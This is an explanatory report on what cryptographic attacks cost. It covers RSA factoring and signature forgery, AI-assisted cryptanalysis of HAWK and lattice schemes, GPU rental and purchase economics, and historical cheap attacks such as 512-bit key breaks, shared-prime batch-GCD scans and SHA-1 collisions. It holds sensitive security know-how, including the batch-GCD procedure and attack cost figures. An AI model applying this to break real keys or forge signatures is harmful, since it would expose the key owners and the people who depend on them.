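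In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a cheaper way to attack 1,024-bit RSA keys. Its AI agents worked on the problem with cryptographers, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. DeepMind estimates that once the preparation is done, each further 1,024-bit number would cost about a thirtieth as much to factor as with earlier methods of the same kind (*AI留给密码学的时间不多了*, 2026, on the Chinese news site 凤凰网). The comparison is only with those methods, so dividing $27 million by 30 would not give the price of a key. The figure is also an estimate, and DeepMind has not announced a batch of factored keys.

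Sharing the preparation across many keys lowers the average cost per key but raises the upfront cost. Suppose the preparation costs $300 million and each key then costs $1 million. An attacker who wants one key would pay $301 million, and the ordinary sieve would be far cheaper. A thousand keys would cost $1.3 billion, or $1.3 million each. Only a rich organisation with a long list of targets would choose this method, most obviously a national intelligence agency. Such an attacker once had many targets, including the 286 top-level internet domains (the endings of web addresses, such as .org) that still signed their records with 1,024-bit keys in September 2014.

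Special-purpose hardware has a similar effect. By about 2004, cryptographers agreed that a purpose-built machine costing well under $1 billion could break a 1,024-bit key in a year. Chips built only to factor numbers can do more of that work per dollar than GPUs, but the attacker has to pay to design and manufacture them before breaking the first key, and can't return them or use them for anything else afterwards. Renting enough computing power to break one key now costs around $27 million, so building such a machine would make sense only for breaking many keys. GPUs also suit the batch method, which relies on testing huge numbers of values independently.

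### Forging a signature without finding the key

An RSA private key can sign messages as well as decrypt them. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature, which is how a web browser confirms that it has reached a bank's real site. An attacker who factors N gets the private key and can sign anything with it. In September 2026, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and the French institute Inria forged a signature for a 1,024-bit key without factoring it.

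The forgery took about 1,380 core-years, which would cost between $240,000 and $670,000 at the 2 to 5.5 cents per core-hour used earlier to compare CPUs with GPUs. Factoring the same key would take 900 GPU-years, or about 540,000 core-years if one GPU does the work of 600 older cores. That is about 400 times as much work as the forgery, though the cores may not have been of the same speed. Factoring would cost $27 million, only about 40 to 110 times as much as the forgery, because GPUs do this kind of work more cheaply than CPUs.

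The attack worked only because the key's owner signed a great many values chosen by the attacker. One forgery takes four billion of these signatures, according to Antipov (2026) in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. A server producing a thousand signatures a second would need 46 days to make that many, and its operator might well notice. The attack also requires "textbook" RSA, which signs a number exactly as received. Most systems first scramble the message and add padding, so the attacker can't choose what the owner signs.

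Some privacy services sign values they cannot read so that they can't trace their users. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, names services from Apple and Cloudflare as possible targets. Ferreira considers the attack within reach of states but not yet very practical, whereas TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) calls it practical against 1,024-bit keys. The computing is affordable, so whether the attack is practical depends mostly on whether a real service would supply the signatures.

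DeepMind repeated the computation in November. Two AI agents solved the same problem with the same algorithm in under four days, 凤凰网 reports. They used 391 core-years, and the original took 3.5 times as many. At the same prices, 391 core-years would cost between $70,000 and $190,000. Finishing so quickly took at least 35,000 cores on average. Because the algorithm was the same, the saving presumably came from better programming and settings, perhaps helped by faster processors.

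The forgery itself takes a lot of computation as well as programming. It runs at nearly the speed of the special number field sieve, a version of the method that normally works only for numbers of an unusual form, such as those just below a power of two. For this version, the constant in the formula is (32/9)^(1/3), or about 1.526, instead of 1.923. The smaller constant saves more computation as keys get longer. Scaling up from DeepMind's 391 core-years suggests that forging a signature for a 2,048-bit key would take around 6 billion core-years and cost more than $1 trillion.

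No one is going to spend that much on a signature. But the attack takes about a hundred thousand times less work than factoring the key, and the price of computing would have to halve 17 times to save as much. TechSpot reports that the attack lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses, though it threatens neither in practice.

### What a new idea can save

The dollar figures for RSA hold only if nobody has a better method. Several results in 2026 show how quickly better methods of attacking other kinds of encryption can appear, and how hard it can be to estimate what using them would cost.

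In July Anthropic published a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a defence against quantum computers. Experts had already reviewed HAWK in two rounds. One researcher working with Claude found the weakness in about 60 hours, according to 凤凰网. Running Claude on GPUs for those hours must have cost far less than $27 million. Training Claude took far more computing, but Anthropic had already paid for that, and many other customers use the same model. This is the best case for thinking that ideas matter more than hardware, since renting more GPUs would not have helped someone attacking HAWK in the old way.

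Anthropic's results on lattices, published in November, are an example of the opposite problem. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions, and several of NIST's new encryption standards depend on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. On 16 November Anthropic gave several cryptographers a set of mathematical results, including a new way for a quantum computer to attack lattices with a particular repeating structure.

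Two weeks later, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers who assess such reports, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The assessment gives the attack's running time as roughly n^(log n) when the number of components in the lattice is fixed, where n is the size of each component. That grows far more slowly than the running time of earlier attacks, but against the standards as used in practice, the new attack is much worse than the old ones. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. By comparison, the formula for the number field sieve gives about 2^117 ordinary operations for a 2,048-bit RSA key, which is already out of reach.

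This is because, as with the o(1) term, a formula describes what happens as n grows, while an attacker has to pay for a particular n. The two main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, fix n at 256 and add components to become more secure, so they don't grow in the way that helps the new attack most. Anthropic also found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the research weakens the mathematics behind two standards "only slightly".

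CIRG still expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards cheaper to break. It recommends that organisations continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can, and combine schemes that depend on different mathematics. Combining schemes is a sensible precaution against new methods of attack in particular, because a longer key protects against someone with more GPUs but may not help if someone has found a flaw in the scheme.

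A few companies may have important results whose cost nobody else can estimate. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems. They wrote that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

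The weaknesses may be in RSA, but US agencies did not name an algorithm, and RSA is only one of the systems that the new standards will replace, so the announcement fits other explanations equally well. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had heard many rumours that an AI company could factor large numbers quickly, but was unsure whether to believe them, 凤凰网 reports. Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, found no public evidence of this.

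If someone had a much faster way to factor, the $31 quadrillion cost of breaking a 2,048-bit key would not apply to them, and the $27 million cost for a 1,024-bit key might not either. Outsiders could not work out the new cost without knowing the method. CIRG has asked AI companies to share which systems they attacked, which ones resisted, and how much effort they spent on each, which would at least show how hard the companies had tried. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery for the unpublished weaknesses.

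## What do GPUs cost to rent or buy, and who can get them?

The factoring costs so far use Lu's price of $3.40 per hour for a B200 GPU, which was cheap for autumn 2026. The *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, a page from Silicon Data, which tracks computing prices, puts the rental price of a B200 at $6.94 an hour on 21 November. At that rate, the GPU time for Lu's run would cost about $820,000 instead of $400,000, and breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost about $55 million instead of $27 million. Lu's price is closer to what customers with five-year contracts pay.

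### Prices in late 2026

The A100 is the oldest NVIDIA data-centre GPU that customers still commonly rent. The H100 and H200 belong to the next generation, Hopper, and the B200 and B300 to the one after that, Blackwell. The table compares Silicon Data's readings with the rates in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, which apply to GPUs that customers reserve for fixed dates.

| GPU | Silicon Data, 21 November 2026 | AWS reserved, from July 2026 |
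|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.64 | $1.48–2.21 |
| H100 | $3.10 | $4.72–5.19 |
| H200 | – | $5.97–6.87 |
| B200 | $6.94 | $12.36 |
| B300 | $7.59 | $14.04 |

AWS has since raised at least one of these rates. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists a reserved H100 on AWS at $5.97 an hour. Elsewhere, it lists H100s from $1.49 an hour on Vast.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out their own machines, to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. Google's list price in July was higher, at $88.49 an hour for a machine with eight H100s, or about $11.06 per GPU, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026).

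The chip is the same in each case, but the customer also pays for the network, the storage, the support and some confidence that the machine will keep working. For a prime search, the $1.49 machine may be just as good. The lowest advertised price is a poor guide to the cost of coupled work, which needs a linked cluster.

A B200 costs a little over twice as much per hour as an H100, but it can be cheaper for some jobs. According to Temple 8, an investment newsletter, it runs language models about four times as fast. That speedup depends on four-bit arithmetic, which is too imprecise for most climate simulations and of little use in factoring. The newest chips may therefore be poor value outside AI, because their price reflects what they are worth to AI companies.

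Older GPUs have become cheaper to rent. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks posted prices at 75 providers. The median on-demand price for the oldest group of GPUs fell from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Part of that rise must come from a change in which GPUs were available, since B200s had barely reached the market in October 2024.

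### From falling prices to a shortage

The research firm SemiAnalysis has followed H100 prices since 2023. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a general index, in which the largest clouds count most, and the usual range for a one-year contract:

| Period | General index, per H100-hour | One-year contract, per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
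| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

GPU rental prices fell for two years as supply caught up with demand after the 2023 shortage. Rental companies had spare GPUs and competed to rent them out. AWS also cut its on-demand price for H100s by up to 45% in June 2025 (*Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances*, 2025). Most people in the industry expected H100 prices to fall further once Blackwell chips arrived.

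The price of one-year rental contracts for H100s rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes this mainly to demand for running AI models, especially coding agents and image and video generators. Memory chips also became several times more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some rental companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which made the shortage worse.

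B200 prices rose faster. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, reports that they went from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later, and that the jumps tended to come around major AI model releases. That timing fits the explanation that demand raised prices, though AI companies release models so often that some releases would have coincided with a price rise anyway.

AWS raised its reservation prices too. The January increase was about 15% for H200s, judging by the before-and-after prices in ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reports a second increase in July. A reserved H100 in Ohio cost $3.93 an hour in March 2025 and 52% more by October 2026.

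The general index in the table hardly moved in early 2026, even though SemiAnalysis marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February. Rental companies rarely change their posted on-demand prices, so when demand rises, their machines fill up first and prices may rise months later. In March, the index showed H100s close to their lowest price since 2023, but a customer might have been unable to rent any.

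### What the customer is promised

On-demand capacity is the simplest kind. The customer starts a machine, pays for the time it runs and stops it when the work is done. The provider doesn't promise that a machine will be free when the customer wants to start, which matters far more for a thousand GPUs than for one. On-demand machines suit tests, short jobs and work of unpredictable length.

Spot capacity is usually cheaper, but the provider can take it back. The discount seems to have shrunk since the 60–90% that the study *GFS* reported in 2025. Alpha One Index's *Cloud GPU Pricing Index* compares H100 prices in early 2026:

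| Provider | On-demand | Spot | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| RunPod | $2.49 | $1.89 | 24% |
| Google Cloud | $3.67 | $2.25 | 39% |
| AWS | $3.93 | $2.50 | 36% |

This index is anonymous, and the on-demand price it gives for Google is a third of Google's July list price, so the figures are rough. If the true discount is around 36%, using spot machines for the independent nine tenths of Lu's run would cut the cost from $400,000 to about $270,000, rather than $180,000.

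In a shortage, the spot discount can disappear. SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s on AWS in spring 2026. AWS was then charging about $10.30 an hour for a reserved B200, assuming the July price increase was 20%. Those customers were paying more for machines they could lose at two minutes' notice, presumably because they could get no others.

With a short reservation, the customer books a fixed number of GPUs for fixed dates. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* describes one such service, which customers can book up to eight weeks ahead. They must pay in full when they book and can't cancel. In return, AWS guarantees the machines and places each block's machines close together on a fast network. This suits coupled work that will finish in days or weeks. Someone repeating Lu's factorisation could reserve 128 B200s for four days to do the linear algebra, at a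 cost of about $152,000, and do the sieving on whatever machines were cheapest.

Most GPU rentals, by value, are on longer contracts. Customers negotiate each contract privately and typically pay about a quarter in advance. These contracts only make sense for customers with enough work to fill the whole term, such as companies that train models continuously or serve them to users.

The price falls steeply with the length of the commitment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, collected prices from the disclosures of companies that build AI data centres, which they quote per megawatt of power. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GPUs of the GB300 type (B300 chips that share a rack), or 480 per megawatt. Dividing by the number of GPU-hours in a year gives rough hourly prices:

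| Commitment | Price per megawatt per year | Approximate price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | $40 million | $9.50 |
| 3 years | Over $20 million | Over $4.80 |
| 5 years | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.40 |

The chips differ between contracts, and some of the five-year contracts may date from before prices rose. SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported in April that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand machines, because some companies were paying extra to secure future supply. But these complications probably don't explain all of a two- to fourfold price gap. The company renting out the GPUs also has reason to charge less for a five-year contract, because it can borrow against the contract and doesn't have to find another customer as soon.

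### Buying instead of renting

A buyer can estimate how much use would make a purchase worthwhile:

break-even hours = purchase cost per GPU ÷ (rental price − hourly running cost)

Temple 8 puts the price of a B200 at about $40,000 in late 2025 and forecast a rise during 2026 because of the cost of memory. A GPU also needs a server, network and storage. If its share of these adds $20,000, the total is $60,000. At 480 GPUs per megawatt, each accounts for about 2.1 kilowatts, including cooling and other shared equipment. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour then costs 21 cents an hour. Allowing another 49 cents for space, repairs and staff brings the running cost to 70 cents an hour.

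At Silicon Data's rental price of $6.94, the break-even point is $60,000 ÷ $6.24, or about 9,600 hours. That is 13 months if the GPU is never idle. The next table shows how long it takes when the GPU has work for only part of the time:

| Rental price avoided | Break-even hours | In use all the time | Half the time | A tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.40 (Lu's price) | 22,200 | 2.5 years | 5.1 years | 25 years |
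| $6.94 (Silicon Data) | 9,600 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 11 years |
| $12.36 (AWS reserved) | 5,100 | 7 months | 1.2 years | 5.9 years |

These break-even times are slightly too short for owners whose GPUs are often idle, because the owners still pay rent and salaries when the machines aren't running. Doubling the price of electricity would delay the middle break-even point by only two weeks of continuous use.

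Resale value matters more. If the owner can eventually sell the equipment for $15,000 per GPU, the net purchase cost falls to $45,000 per GPU and the break-even point falls from 9,600 hours to 7,200. Selling has become easier, at least for older chips. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that a marketplace for them opened in July. The $15,000 figure is a guess, and the actual resale price will depend on GPU rental rates at the time.

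The formula's main weakness is that it assumes a constant rental price. Someone who bought H100s in late 2023 to avoid paying $6.62 an hour would have seen the index fall gradually by 57% over two years, so the purchase would have taken considerably longer to pay for itself than the formula predicted. Rental prices rose after October 2025, which shortened the payback time for anyone who bought then. Buying a GPU is financially risky because the return depends on future rental prices, and a large company can absorb a loss more easily than a laboratory with one grant.

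Building a whole data centre costs more. Cape Fear Advisors quotes Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, as saying that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, or roughly $104,000 per GPU. Construction alone therefore costs around $10 million per megawatt per year when spread over five years, about the same as the cheapest five-year contract. So the largest customers can rent at close to cost, while someone who needs the same GPUs for three months pays about four times as much.

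Renting is cheaper for a single large job. Renting a thousand B200s for ten days would cost $1.7 million at Silicon Data's price, while buying them would cost $60 million. A buyer who resold them afterwards would need to recover more than 97% of the purchase price to spend less than a renter.

Buying makes more sense for someone who can wait and whose work splits into independent tasks. For $960,000, they could buy two servers with eight B200s each. Running continuously for a year, the servers would provide 140,000 GPU-hours, about as many as $1 million would rent, and the buyer would still own the servers afterwards. The two servers could do the 13.5 GPU-years of work in Lu's factorisation in about ten months. The price of GPUs therefore doesn't stop a small institution from running a computation of that size if it can wait and has the software.

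### What $1 million can obtain

A thousand GPUs for ten days is 240,000 GPU-hours, so a customer with $1 million can afford to pay $4.17 for each:

| GPU and price | Cost of 1,000 GPUs for ten days | GPUs that $1 million rents for ten days |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $3.10 (Silicon Data) | $0.74 million | 1,340 |
| H100 at $5.97 (AWS reserved, October) | $1.43 million | 700 |
| B200 at $6.94 (Silicon Data) | $1.67 million | 600 |
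| B200 at $12.36 (AWS reserved, July) | $2.97 million | 340 |

The first row looks affordable, but it requires a provider with a thousand H100s available. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that even 64 were hard to find and that half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find GPUs, so it knows this market well, but it may hear mostly from people who are having trouble.

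The number of companies renting out GPUs is a poor guide to how many GPUs a customer can get. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) counted 323 providers in September, up from 209 in the previous review, but reported that supply had "gone to zero". Customers with coupled work also need a good provider, and the review awarded a medal for quality to only 19 of the 77 it assessed.

The shortage may have eased since. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a surplus that had suddenly appeared in the preceding weeks. It is too early to tell whether this will last. Silicon Data's prices from the same month, at least for B200s, were still well above those of early spring. Dealers' unsold servers would also have to be linked together before someone could rent them as a cluster for ten days.

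Even when a provider has spare machines, it sets quotas that cap how many machines of a certain type one account can run at once. New accounts usually start with low GPU quotas and have to ask for more, and the provider may ask who the customer is and what the machines are for. AWS doesn't count reserved blocks towards its on-demand quotas, so reserving GPUs may be easier for a new customer who can afford it.

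Each of those blocks can contain at most 64 machines, or 512 GPUs, and an organisation can hold at most 256 machines, or 2,048 GPUs, on any date. A thousand GPUs would take two blocks, and AWS promises to place machines close together only within a block. Two blocks would be fine for sieving but possibly not for a tightly coupled simulation.

The most realistic large purchase for a newcomer with $1 million is therefore probably a block of 512 H100s for 13 days, at about $950,000, if AWS has one available in the next eight weeks. AWS doesn't offer blocks that large for every chip in every region. The block would provide about 160,000 GPU-hours, two thirds of the 240,000-hour goal. If the work can be split into independent jobs, the customer could rent smaller batches from several providers and might get all 240,000 hours within the budget.

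Most large specialist providers prefer contracts of at least a year, and some have stopped renting out single machines, according to SemiAnalysis. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, a thousand H100s would cost $20.6 million for a year, and a 25% advance payment would be more than $5 million. A customer with $1 million could rent 48 H100s for the year. This would provide 420,000 GPU-hours, far more than any of the ten-day options at AWS, but the customer would have to spread the computation over the year.

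### Who gets the better terms

AWS charges a university, a start-up and a large company the same published rate for a reserved block of GPUs. ITPro reports that the customers are mostly large organisations with big cloud budgets, but a booking can be as small as one GPU, and small teams can get the same machines.

The terms of longer contracts depend on the customer. A large company with a good credit rating can commit to five years, and its commitment helps the provider borrow. SemiAnalysis describes large cloud companies guaranteeing such deals for AI companies in return for a share of the revenue. Start-ups usually sign for one to three years. During the shortage, providers could demand more money in advance and choose which customers to accept. Nanos and colleagues single out Nebius, one of the two specialist clouds they rate highest, for charging young AI companies premium prices.

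Universities are probably in the weakest position. Their researchers' funding is often tied to one project with a fixed end date, so they can't easily promise five years of payments or pay a quarter of a large contract upfront. They may pay $5.97 an hour for an H100 that a company with a one-year contract gets for less than half as much. Because the difference depends on how long and how securely each can commit, a university may get worse terms than a start-up with the same amount of cash.

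The biggest buyers also reduce the supply left for everyone else. AI companies sign contracts for clusters of 24,000 or 48,000 GPUs, often before construction is finished, and have been renewing contracts on old H100s instead of returning them to the market. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, put the data-centre leases signed between January and mid-October at $1.3 trillion. They expect builders to complete a huge amount of new capacity in 2027, but warn there may not be enough chips to fill it.

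The newcomer's ten-day project takes 240,000 GPU-hours. The tenant of a 24,000-GPU cluster could finish it in ten hours, if someone was willing to interrupt the work already running there.

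## What have individuals and small teams done with rented machines?

Individuals and small teams have used rented machines to break 512-bit RSA keys for $75 each, to attack a widely used security standard for $75,600, and to find a prime with 41 million digits for about $2 million. That $2 million would have covered the GPU time for either factoring record of 2026, even at November's higher price for a B200. Most of these projects date from before 2025, so their costs reflect older prices, but current prices give a rough idea of what the same work would cost now.

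### Short RSA keys

Volunteers took eight months to factor the 129-digit number RSA-129 in 1994. The blogger natmchugh (2015) factored it again on Google's cloud in little more than a day. The computing cost about $30, which a free trial covered.

natmchugh ran CADO-NFS on four small machines, the most that Google allowed a free account in one region. They finished the sieving in 22 hours, but the next step crashed because the main machine had only 1.8 gigabytes of memory. natmchugh copied the files to a machine with 13 gigabytes, restarted the program, and had the factors a few hours later. An owner with the same problem would have had to go and buy memory.

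Today a six-core home computer is enough to factor RSA-129. Stamm-Wilbrandt did it in 3 hours and 11 minutes, or about 19 core-hours. Renting that much computing would cost about a dollar or less at the 2 to 5.5 cents per core-hour used earlier.

Keys of 512 bits were common in the 1990s, partly because the United States restricted the export of stronger encryption. After the 1994 factoring of RSA-129, Atkins, Graff and colleagues judged in *THE MAGIC WORDS ARE SQUEAMISH OSSIFRAGE* that an organisation would need a few million dollars to break a 512-bit key.

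By 2012 one person could break a 512-bit key for $75. Zachary Harris noticed that Google was signing its email with a key of that size. Muffett, in *How to make a security geek feel very old*, quotes Harris as saying that such keys took about 72 hours each to break on Amazon's cloud. Heninger (2013), in *Factoring as a Service*, broke one faster but paid more. Valenta, Cohney and colleagues got the time below four hours in a 2015 project that grew out of Heninger's work and was also called *Factoring as a Service*.

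More recent attempts have mostly used machines people already had. Yurichev (2022) used a home computer in *How to crack RSA-512 on off-the-shelf hardware in 4 days*, and so did McPherrin (2026) in *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*. Januszewski and Heinrichs used GPUs at their university's computing centre. The first two rows of the table come from a list by Valenta and colleagues.

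| Date | Who | Machines | Time | Rental bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A large academic team | Not rented | 7 months | – |
| 2009 | Moody | One computer | 2.5 months | – |
| 2012 | Harris | One Amazon machine | 72 hours | $75 |
| 2013 | Heninger | 16 Amazon spot machines | 44 hours | $241 |
| 2015 | Valenta and colleagues | Amazon cluster | Under 4 hours | $75 |
| 2022 | Yurichev | Own six-core computer | 4 days | – |
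| July 2026 | Januszewski and Heinrichs | 64 university H100s | 701 GPU-hours | – |
| September 2026 | McPherrin | Own 16-core desktop | 32 hours | – |

In the 2015 run on a rented cluster, polynomial selection took 120 CPU-hours, sieving 2,800 and linear algebra 250. The first two steps, about 92% of the work, could be split into independent tasks. Amazon's machines had 36 virtual cores each, so the run needed roughly 88 machine-hours. These would have cost $157 at the on-demand price of $1.783 an hour, or $31 at the lowest spot price of $0.35. The team therefore needed at least some spot machines to bring the bill down to $75.

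Valenta and colleagues could not rent as many machines as they wanted. They found that Amazon was running close to capacity, and that prices jumped when they launched a cluster of just 50 machines. Larger clusters also had more frequent machine failures.

Even the independent jobs were hard to run on a large cluster, because the part of CADO-NFS that hands them out could not keep up. The team replaced it with Slurm, a standard scheduling program. Slurm could not accept so many small jobs at once, so the team grouped them into batches.

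With CADO-NFS, the linear algebra took longer when the team added machines, because the machines spent so much time exchanging data. The team switched to another free program, Msieve, and paid for faster networking. It also collected more relations than it needed, which was cheap work that the machines could do independently. The extra relations made the matrix smaller, which reduced the amount of linear algebra.

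The $75 doesn't include the cost of that development, and Amazon sponsored the research bill. Others could then avoid most of the cost because the team released its *Factoring as a Service* scripts, which start a cluster on Amazon and factor a 512-bit number for less than $100.

McPherrin broke two keys that belonged to E-Certify, a defunct Canadian certificate authority (a company that vouches for the identity of websites). Netscape's browser trusted both keys in 1999. With the private keys, McPherrin could issue certificates for any website, though only a copy of that old browser with its clock set back would accept them. McPherrin ran CADO-NFS on the desktop, without GPUs, and broke the first key in 32 hours and the second in 29. Renting 16 cores for 32 hours would cost between $10 and $28.

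The Paderborn run would have cost far more to rent, about $2,200 at Silicon Data's November price for an H100, because it used the slower quadratic sieve. In Januszewski and Heinrichs' measurements, an H100 factored the 100-digit RSA-100 in 51 seconds, and an RTX 5070 Ti, a gaming card, took 85 seconds. Someone renting for independent work of this kind may gain little from a data-centre GPU.

### Eleven million keys for $5

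In 2012, a small team broke more than 16,000 RSA keys of 1,024 bits in an hour and a half, for $5 (Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues, *Factoring 1024-bit RSA*). The team looked for keys that shared a prime instead of using the number field sieve.

Two keys that share a prime are both insecure, because the shared prime is their greatest common divisor, which is quick to compute even for enormous numbers. For example, the greatest common divisor of 1,817 (23 × 79) and 2,323 (23 × 101) is 23, which factors both. Keys should never share a prime by chance, because there are so many primes to choose from. But some devices, such as routers, generate their keys soon after being switched on, before they have collected enough random data, so several may end up with the same prime.

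The team scanned the internet and collected 11,170,883 different keys. Comparing every pair would take about 62 trillion calculations, or two years at a million a second. A method by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein avoids this:

1. Multiply all the keys together, first in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, until there is a single product P.
2. For each key N, find the remainder when P is divided by N². Working back down through the pairs makes this fast.
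3. Divide the remainder by N. The result is the product of all the other keys, reduced to a number smaller than N.
4. Find the greatest common divisor of that result and N. If it is more than 1, N shares a prime with another key.

If most of the keys had 1,024 bits, P would fill about 1.4 gigabytes, so a single rented machine could hold it. The team's 350-line program factored 16,717 keys, including 16,477 of 1,024 bits and 29 of 2,048 bits.

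Keyfactor, a security company, later ran a larger search on one rented Microsoft machine. The company collected 75 million keys in use, added 100 million certificates from public logs, and broke nearly 250,000 keys.

By the earlier estimate, factoring one sound 1,024-bit key would cost $27 million. The $5 search broke only 0.15% of the keys, and an attacker could not choose which ones. The search is therefore no use for attacking a particular bank, but it is enough for someone willing to break into any badly made device.

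### SHA-1 on gaming cards

SHA-1 is a hash function that turns a file of any length into a short, 160-bit fingerprint. Many systems sign the fingerprint instead of the file. If an attacker can make two files with the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on one is also valid for the other. Finding a collision by trying files at random would take about 2⁸⁰ attempts, but weaknesses in SHA-1 allow an attacker to find one with far fewer.

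A team that included Google researchers published the first SHA-1 collision in 2017. Tom's Hardware's *New 'Shambles' Attack Against SHA-1 Shows It's Finally Time to Ditch It* puts the cost at $110,000 of rented cloud computing. This is probably an estimate of what renting would have cost, because the team could use Google's own machines.

For the next attack, Leurent and Peyrin paid to rent 900 GTX 1060 gaming cards for two months in 2019. They announced the result, a chosen-prefix collision, in 2020 and describe it in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*. In this kind of collision, the attacker can choose a different beginning for each file, such as two different names, which makes forgery much easier.

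Leurent and Peyrin first estimated that spot machines from Amazon or Google would cost about $160,000. But their GPUs did not need to exchange much data, so they rented from a company that offered gaming and cryptocurrency-mining cards in ordinary PCs. It charged $37,800 a month for 150 machines with six GPUs each, or about 6 cents per GPU-hour.

They first had each GPU calculate long chains of fingerprints independently, while a separate computer sorted half a terabyte of results to find chains that met. This stage took 34 days instead of the expected three weeks or so because they were unlucky. They then needed nine more pieces of data in sequence. Preparing the search for each one by hand took between a few hours and a few days, during which the rented GPUs did nothing useful.

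About a quarter of the GPU time paid for in the attack described in "SHA-1 is a Shambles" was wasted. The paper estimated that repeating the attack with less waste, at the lower prices of a few months later, would cost about $50,000. An ordinary collision would cost $11,000, well below the roughly $43,000 that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had projected in 2012 for 2021.

Rental prices suggest that a chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 still cost more than $10,000 in 2025, although Leurent and Peyrin had expected it to cost less by then. *How many RTX 5090 do you need to find a SHA-1 collision* (2025), from drand, a project that publishes random numbers, priced an ordinary collision in January 2025 at just under $12,000 on rented RTX 4090s. A chosen-prefix collision takes about four times as much work.

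At the speed that drand gives for an RTX 4090, an ordinary collision takes about 19,000 GPU-hours and a chosen-prefix one about 71,000. The 2026 project on unsafe prompts, described earlier, paid about 81 cents an hour for this GPU, including setup time. The next table uses that price for the SHA-1 attacks and the core-hour prices above for factoring:

| Computation | Earlier price | Estimated price in 2026 |
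|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | $30 (2015) | $0.40–1 |
| 512-bit RSA key | $75 (2015) | $10–28 |
| SHA-1 collision | $11,000 (2020) | $15,000 |
| SHA-1 chosen-prefix collision | $45,000 (2020) | $58,000 |

The factoring became cheaper because newer cores do more work per hour for a similar price. Newer GPUs are also much faster at the SHA-1 attacks, but their price has risen even more. An RTX 4090 does this work about 13 times as fast as a GTX 1060 and costs about 17 times as much to rent. This is probably because people want RTX 4090s for AI, while the older cards were left over from gaming and mining. Someone who found a similar stock of unwanted cards today might still pay less than the costs in the table.

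### A $2 million prime and volunteer computing

In October 2024, Luke Durant, a former NVIDIA programmer, found that 2^136,279,841 − 1 is prime. It has 41,024,320 digits and was then the largest known prime, over 16 million digits longer than the previous record, set in 2018. Primes one less than a power of two are called Mersenne primes, and there is a particularly simple test for them, the Lucas–Lehmer test.

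To test 2^p − 1, start with 4, then repeatedly square the number, subtract 2 and keep the remainder after dividing by 2^p − 1. After p − 2 rounds, the remainder is zero only if 2^p − 1 is prime. For p = 5, the number to test is 31, and the three rounds give 14, 8 and 0, so 31 is prime. Testing Durant's number this way takes more than 136 million rounds on numbers of up to 41 million digits. Each round needs the result of the one before, so a second machine would be little help with the same candidate, though it can test a different one.

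Popular Science's *Man spent $2 million to find new largest prime number* reports that Durant built a network of GPUs in 24 data-centre regions across 17 countries. Newser's *Former Nvidia Worker Makes Big Mathematical Find* adds that the GPUs were under-used and that Durant paid with personal savings. Both articles take the $2 million figure from the Washington Post, so they don't confirm it independently. The money covered the whole search, including the candidates that turned out not to be prime.

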